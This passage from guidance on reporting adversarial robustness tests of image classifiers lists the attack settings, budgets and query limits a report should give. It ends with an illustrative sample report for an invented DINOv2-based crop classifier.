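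- The adaptive attack. The report should say how the tester computed gradients through each part of the defence, and how many steps and random starts the attack used.
- The perturbation budget and the norm, preferably with results for several budgets.
- The query limit, and whether each answer reveals only a label or also scores. If the test allowed no queries, the report should say so.

The report should also give clean accuracy and the share of images that survived every attack. For the invented crop classifier, it might read:

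> The evaluated model is the original release of the small DINOv2 model, frozen, with a linear head for ten classes and no separate defence. The attacks used an L∞ budget of 8/255 and no queries. On 1,000 photographs, clean accuracy was 90%. Accuracy fell to 20% under PGD through the preprocessing, encoder and head, with 100 steps and five random starts. It was 35% under attacks through the encoder alone and with a stand-in head trained on 200 labelled photographs, and 60% under transfer attacks from CLIP, SigLIP and two adversarially trained encoders. The model classified 18% of the photographs correctly under all of these attacks.
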